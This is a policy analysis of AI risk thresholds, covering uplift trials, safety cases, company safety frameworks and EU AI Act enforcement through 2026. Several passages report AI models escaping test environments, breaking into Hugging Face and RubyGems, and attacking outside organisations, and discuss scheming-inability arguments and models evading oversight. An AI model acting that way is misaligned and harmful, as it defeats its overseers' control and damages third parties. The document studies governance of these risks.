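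The tiers weaken the complaint that this burden would hold back harmless models, since a model below the early-warning threshold needs only light testing. A bigger problem, illustrated by the red line on weapons, is that developers of models above the threshold may have no reliable way to meet the burden.

### Whether "substantially increase" can be measured

A regulator applying the words "substantially increase" would have to decide how large an increase counts, at which stage of the work, for whom, and compared with what. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of help, which they call uplift, and their results depend heavily on those choices.

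*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The rest also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Pooling the results for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

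They concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of the work, using the same words as the Beijing statement. But the range of possible effects runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, and the Beijing signatories never said whether a doubling is substantial. A larger trial could narrow the range. By a standard calculation, it would need roughly 300 people in each group to detect a doubling from a success rate of 6.6 per cent, about four times as many as took part.

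The stage of the work matters even more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the evidence, with models helping a great deal with information, substantially with design, and to a low and uncertain degree with the whole chain from idea to weapon. The Beijing line refers to the ability to *design* weapons. On a literal reading, the computer exercises are closer to what the signatories prohibited than the laboratory trial is, though solving biology problems is still a long way from designing a weapon.

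The term "actors" is just as open to interpretation. These trials usually test novices, but the forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and comes first. A model that fails to guide a beginner through a cell culture could still save a trained virologist months of work.

The choice of baseline alone may decide the result. Before releasing its model Beam, the developer Reflection asked whether it helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, an existing open model, did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this as a measure of the marginal risk of release. The comparison is sensible for a company whose users could download the older model anyway. It would be dangerous as a general rule, because each new model might add only a little to the one before, and these small increases could together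 pass the red line without any developer having crossed it.

Even good measurements go out of date as models improve. Hong and colleagues published the result of their 2025 trial six months after it ended, when it already described an older generation of models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers.

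A regulator could still make "substantially increase" measurable by choosing a number, a stage, a type of person and a fixed baseline. Scientists can inform those choices, but how much extra risk to accept is a political decision. Cyberattacks raise the same problem. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risk.

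### Whether a developer can show that a capability is absent

A successful test proves that a model can do something, but failed tests are weaker evidence that it can't. Heron failed 50 times out of 50 on the practice network, but a model with a true success rate of 1 per cent would produce that result about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). An attacker who ran such a model 300 times would have a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 failures in a row. This assumes that the attempts are independent, that the practice network resembles real ones, and that the model is performing as well as it can, which testers cannot take for granted.

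Developers call this type of argument an inability case, meaning that the model is safe because it is not capable enough to do the harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through an example for cyberattacks and finds the argument incomplete. One possible objection is that the example considers only financial harm, while the Beijing red line also covers "equivalent harm".

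Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model secretly pursuing its own aims would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and aware of its own situation to cause severe harm. It concluded that Gemini could not cause severe harm in this way because the model had not shown enough of these abilities in tests. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers praised the company for stating its reasoning unusually openly but questioned whether the tests supported its conclusion. Software failures have caused major damage without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

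Both were accidents, and a deliberate saboteur might have met closer checks. Still, they show that one change can do enormous damage once it gets through ordinary controls, so a model could fail every stealth test and remain dangerous. The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools. DeepMind also had not said what would make the claim no longer valid, even though developers keep working to improve some of the abilities they say their models lack, because those abilities make a product more useful.

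The other kinds of proof that the Beijing signatories named were mostly out of reach. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research into the inner workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen safety arguments, and that there were few formal guarantees for frontier systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that, as models improve, developers will also have to argue from effective safeguards and good governance. Such arguments may well justify a release, but they do not show that a capability is absent. They therefore satisfy the Beijing red lines only if a regulator counts the safeguards as part of the system.

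Defenders of the rule can accept all this and still argue that if nobody can show a very capable model is safe, developers should wait. The rule would then amount to a ban until the science improves. The Venice signatories softened it by writing that states "could" require expert approval. States that did require it would need many more reviewers than they have. The six outsiders spent about four person-months reviewing one argument about one model, working mostly from published documents, and could not establish whether DeepMind had used the argument in deciding to release the model.

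## The Seoul commitments of May 2024 and developers' own thresholds

Between the Beijing and Venice dialogues, sixteen AI companies made their own promises about thresholds by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They signed at the successor to the Bletchley summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul and online on 21–22 May 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Zhipu's Zhang Peng had signed the Beijing red lines two months earlier.

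### What the companies promised

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards, before the next summit in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, groups the promises under three outcomes on risk management, accountability and transparency.

The strongest commitments concerned thresholds. Each company promised to define the level at which a model's risks become intolerable, test whether its models were approaching that level, and explain in advance which safeguards it would apply. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.

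That is close to what the IDAIS scientists had asked for, except that the Ditchley and Beijing signatories wanted developers to convince a regulator. Under the Seoul commitments, the company picks the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. Yoshua Bengio called the commitments an important step but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

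There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At Bletchley, four developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Three of them had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping the Seoul promise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came up with the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Four more companies had signed the commitments by then, bringing the total to twenty, so at least eight signatories had published nothing that METR counted. None of the twelve frameworks came from a Chinese company.

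### Severe-risk thresholds from Seoul to New Delhi

On the second day in Seoul, government ministers also agreed to work on thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless mitigated, hoping to have proposals ready for the French summit. One danger they named, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), was a model's ability "to evade human oversight" by deceiving people or copying itself. Both behaviours were already on the Beijing list of red lines.

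Chinese officials, academics and company representatives joined the discussions on safety. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, does not list China among the ten countries that issued the leaders' declaration with the European Union.

The Paris summit of February 2025 did not produce shared thresholds. Its French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda well beyond safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 did not produce them either, so companies had to decide for themselves what counted as a severe risk.

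### One threshold from test to release

In August 2026, OpenAI applied its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to a model largely in public. The framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI has to have safeguards in place during development.

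The model was Astra, and the threshold was Critical for cybersecurity.

1. *Definition.* A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.
2. *Evaluation.* In early August, OpenAI's internal tests showed large advances in coding and hacking. Together with expert assessments, they led the company to conclude on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. Earlier models had reached only High.
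3. *Internal report.* The framework has staff put the evidence before a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own people, which makes a recommendation.
4. *Decision.* The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.
5. *Safeguards.* OpenAI isolated its test environments, tightened protection of the model's files, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

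Most of these details come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which the company published the day after it reached its conclusion. The announcement contains no test scores, so outsiders could not check the judgement. But OpenAI did act on a doubt, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, which came close to the burden of proof that the Beijing signatories wanted.

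On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and that its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI released the model two days later (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The public got a version without the strongest hacking abilities, which OpenAI reserved for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

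The four weeks between the first warning and the release are good evidence that a company's own threshold can slow its work, though the threshold was not the only cause. During recent testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The new monitoring checks every token, should raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 per cent to the computation required. OpenAI could have had it running earlier, but a framework triggers safeguards only when the developer notices that a model is near a threshold.

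Under the scientists' Venice framework, Astra's training might have had to wait for independent experts to approve a safety case. OpenAI's definition of Critical is close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, so whether Astra crossed that line depends on whether the limits on access count as part of the system.

### The frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. The table compares it with OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the version included in METR's comparison.

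| | Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities with thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI with unintended goals; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
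| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
| Duty to stop | Only in two defined situations | No release at High, and no further development at Critical, without sufficient safeguards | Conditions for halting both release and development |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Google DeepMind is the only one of the three with a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, but a year later it included harmful manipulation in a separate document on how the company meets Californian and European rules (OpenAI (2026)).

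The Beijing red lines did not specify what to compare a model with, but all three companies have chosen baselines. OpenAI asks whether a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon more than the tools available in 2021 would. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, small improvements from one model to the next still add up.

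Terms such as "significantly help" and "meaningful" are still undefined. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also objected in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to capabilities at the top level, Critical. OpenAI had to work out its response under time pressure when Astra arrived.

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 as guidance for developers in general. It pairs red lines with "yellow lines" that give early warning, much as the Venice scientists had proposed. A model below the yellow line can be released routinely, one between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one over the red line should have its development, release or both suspended. This rule is firmer on paper than Anthropic's current one, but as guidance it does not commit any particular company to stopping.

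### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Companies have revised their frameworks often, and many revisions made some parts stricter and others looser.

| Date | Framework | What became stricter | What became looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Specific duties for each of two levels | Persuasion removed; requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
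| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | – | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | – |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Regular public risk reports and published safety goals | No more general promise to stop |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Trustees can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | – |
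| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Company must disclose that it has redacted a public report | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see unredacted reports |

Two smaller Anthropic updates in between clarified the company's freedom to pause (3.1) and redefined the threshold for novel weapons (3.3).

The timing of some changes invites suspicion. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its stricter security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. The company said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected the risk. That may well be right, but the explanation would have been more convincing if the company had given it a year earlier.

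The most important change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said that it could not commit to following the recommendations alone. It now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

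- Anthropic is clearly in the lead, and no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them.

Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. That is probably the most dangerous case and perhaps the most likely. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not promised to pause.

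Anthropic argues that risk depends on the whole industry. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea and now works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one aim was to create pressure inside companies, since a developer that had declared a model unsafe without certain protections would hurry to build them. The new published goals are supposed to keep up that pressure without the threat of a halt.

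Researchers at GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. They also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). The fear is reasonable, because every company in the race can make the same argument. If each one continues because the others would, no company's threshold will make it stop. Anthropic has added one check, which applies when a decision to go ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must then both approve the risk report.

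### When research counts as automated

The new promises to delay depend on what "highly capable" means. Anthropic defines the term by its threshold for automated AI research, which a model crosses if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause.

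Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computation and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double speed, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic compares this pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models.

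Since July 2026, Anthropic's threshold has excluded cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress stays level or slows. For example, if a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, and AI models doing research brought it back to ninefold, they would have doubled the speed of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that whatever is slowing progress might keep offsetting the acceleration. But the shortage could also end, and the company would then face a sudden acceleration from models that had not triggered the threshold.

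The older threshold was also hard to apply. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked (Anthropic (2026)).

### How the frameworks score

METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. All but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia contain capability thresholds. The Seoul commitments called for conditions for halting both release and development. Nine frameworks give conditions for halting release and eight for halting development, but only six give both. METR recorded whether an element was present, so a vague clause counts as much as a precise one. Its entry for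 Anthropic describes the policy before the company withdrew its general promise to stop.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI gave a harsher assessment of the same twelve companies, scoring them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

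The researchers also calculated that a hypothetical company matching the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which requires the least new science. Any developer could appoint a senior risk officer or bring in internal auditors, as banks do, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a risk officer was also zero. Companies may need better methods before they can make progress on analysing risk.

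Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, outsiders cannot tell why a company set a capability threshold where it did. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed.

The percentages need some caution because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, so a developer could score well with a thorough policy that it ignores. They also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. Still, the texts matter more now that California and the European Union have written such frameworks into their rules. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often accompany the most important actions, including a pause, and a regulator would struggle to show that a company broke a promise worded that way.

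### Self-regulation and outside audits

The main objection to all these frameworks is that a company sets its own limit, measures its own model and can change the limit when the model gets close. Anthropic's record from 2024 is a small example. The company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work. The company deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, and its explanation is plausible, but no outsider had to agree to the new interval.

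Developers can change their internal arrangements just as easily. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team associated with its framework in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.

Companies reply that fixed rules would become outdated. OpenAI wrote most of its framework in 2023, before any model approached the levels it describes, and is now rewriting it with the help of outside organisations. Anthropic found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that lists of required safeguards for future models were too rigid. These are good reasons to let somebody revise the thresholds, but they do not show that the company should be the one to do it.

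Anthropic partly agrees, writing in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all frontier developers, deciding which of them must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. This is close to the IDAIS proposal. For now, the company requires itself to get an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The trustees can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their conclusions, except for confidential details.

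Brundage and colleagues, including Bengio, want to make such scrutiny routine. They argue that publishing more information will not be enough, because many important details have to stay confidential and only experts can interpret them. They propose that independent auditors interview staff and see non-public material, including training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of decisions. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They would also state the conditions under which their findings hold, so that a finding no longer applies when the system changes.

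The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors and mostly covers a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for frontier AI in general. They want the leading developers to move soon to the second level, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

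Auditors have conflicts of interest too, especially if the company they examine pays them. The proposal would make them disclose financial ties, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry, and standardise contracts so that developers cannot seek out a lenient auditor. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Buyers and insurers could create demand for audits, for instance if governments required them before buying AI for health care or defence.

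Such audits would largely answer the complaint that companies measure their own models, because auditors could choose the tests. They would do less about companies setting their own limits. Auditors would compare a developer's conduct with its stated policy, the law and best industry practice, so a company could loosen its policy and still pass where the law sets no requirement and industry practice is poor. Checking even existing promises will be difficult for some time. Brundage and colleagues say the two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible, so auditors would still have to take some of a developer's claims on trust.

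## Laws since 2023 that set thresholds by training compute

Auditors who check a developer against its own policy need an external limit to compare that policy with. Governments have begun to set such limits, mostly as amounts of training compute measured in FLOP. The table lists six attempts, one of which never became law.

| Instrument | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
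|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | None of its own | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
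| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs | Keep the ability to shut the model down; yearly audit; no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; the main duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
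| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further criteria | Assess and reduce risks, monitor for incidents, report to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

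### The American order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 the day before the Ditchley statement came out. It required developers of the models it covered to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models' files, and the results of their safety tests. The order defined these models by their capabilities, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to design a biological weapon. There was no agreed test for such capabilities, so the order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria. That threshold was still in place when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

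Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster's top speed reached 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips. Running at half that speed, such a cluster would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days. The government could therefore compare the runs that developers reported with the machines capable of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits the order with showing that such reporting is workable, but adds that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to mislead. The order gave the government no new power to block a model whose reports looked alarming.

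### How a model comes under the EU's stricter rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses training compute as evidence of capability. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

1. *Estimate.* The provider estimates the total before the main training run begins. It has to include later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data, so the count is broader than the one Heim and Koessler proposed.
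2. *Notification.* The provider tells the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it.
3. *Rebuttal.* With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. A model trained on a narrow kind of data might qualify if it did badly on general tests. The provider has to make the case, and the model stays in the category unless the Commission accepts it.
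4. *Designation.* The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the category. It considers the number of parameters, the training data, test results, the model's autonomy and its number of users, and presumes a large market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would have to notify the Commission. The provider of the version that used only a tenth of its parameters per token would not, but the Commission could still designate that version if it performed as well as the leading models.

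The Commission must know about a model before it can designate it. A panel of independent scientists can help by sending a formal alert about systemic risk to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models (Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026)). Most of the panel's members are academics, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

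The notification rule comes closer to the register that the Ditchley signatories wanted than any rule in another large jurisdiction outside China. It applies before training, an earlier stage than in the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed. The rebuttal rule also puts part of the burden of proof on the developer, as the Beijing signatories had asked. But the provider does not need the Commission's approval to train or release the model, so the Act falls well short of a licensing system.

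Once a model is in the category, its provider must test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The provider must also assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Providers of open-weight models in the category have the same safety duties as providers of closed ones.

### What the EU's code of practice asks

The Act covers those duties in less than a page, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns them into specific steps. Independent experts drafted the code, and Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs for the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show the AI Office that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta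 refused to sign.

The safety chapter replaces the compute threshold with capability thresholds. A signatory writes a safety framework and examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and includes at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. It also estimates when a model will reach that tier and describes the safeguards the model will need. The tiers resemble the early-warning thresholds of the Venice statement, which came out as the drafting began.

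Before releasing the model, the signatory sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It must also use independent outside testers, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory searched for qualified testers and found none.

A signatory must submit its first report on a serious incident within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying itself to an outside system), ten days of a death, and fifteen days of other serious harm.

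The code is considerably stronger than the Seoul commitments because a regulator receives the evidence and can punish a provider for breaking the underlying law. But each provider still writes its own risk tiers and decides what risk is acceptable. The AI Office can dispute that decision but has no fixed number to compare it with.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

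Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and require providers to correct problems, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An implementing regulation followed on 10 August. Its official text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers how a provider must give testers access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts and how a company can respond before being fined.

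The AI Office began by sending providers a "Simple request for information" on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, received requests, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

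That question had become urgent over the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the two cases as the first real test of the law.

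By late November the Commission wanted more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, four months after the Commission gained its powers, Bloomberg reported that it was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

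That is not especially slow for a new regulator, but companies replace their models faster than the regulator can complete the procedure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, less than a month after announcing that the model might have reached the company's Critical threshold. A regulator that exchanges letters with a company for months will often be investigating a model that the company has already replaced.

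Staffing is part of the difficulty. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Virkkunen had said earlier that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

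The six outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety argument took about four person-months to review that one argument about one model. At that rate, the unit's 36 people could review a little over a hundred arguments a year if they did nothing else. A single model may need an argument for each of the code's four dangers, so the unit could cover the leading models but not every version that more than 30 companies release.

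The AI Office also depends on what companies tell it. In November, Stuart Russell, one of the conveners at Ditchley, signed an open letter with several European organisations and members of the European Parliament. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check reported computation and test results. Without such checks, a company that understated its computation could avoid the stricter rules unless the Commission designated its model.

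In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission later admitted OpenAI had not filed the incident report the Act required. The omission had no immediate consequence, possibly because the Commission could not yet enforce the reporting requirement in May.

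### Whether the Act is enough for rogue AI

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters on 9 October 2026 that the AI Act could deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. She rejected technology companies' complaints that the law was already out of date. She argued that lawmakers had prepared for new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and monitoring throughout a model's life. The same day, she addressed a special meeting of the scientific panel about models that had escaped their developers' control.

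The Commission has extensive powers over models on the European market. A month earlier, its spokesman Thomas Regnier had said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The 7 per cent maximum that Reuters gave applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the law, agrees that the powers exist but says the AI Office needs money, expertise and political backing to use them.

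But the escapes happened during testing, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, based on placing something on the market, and that experts disagree on how it applies to a model still in testing. Lawyers who spoke to Euronews doubted that the Act covered the summer's incidents.

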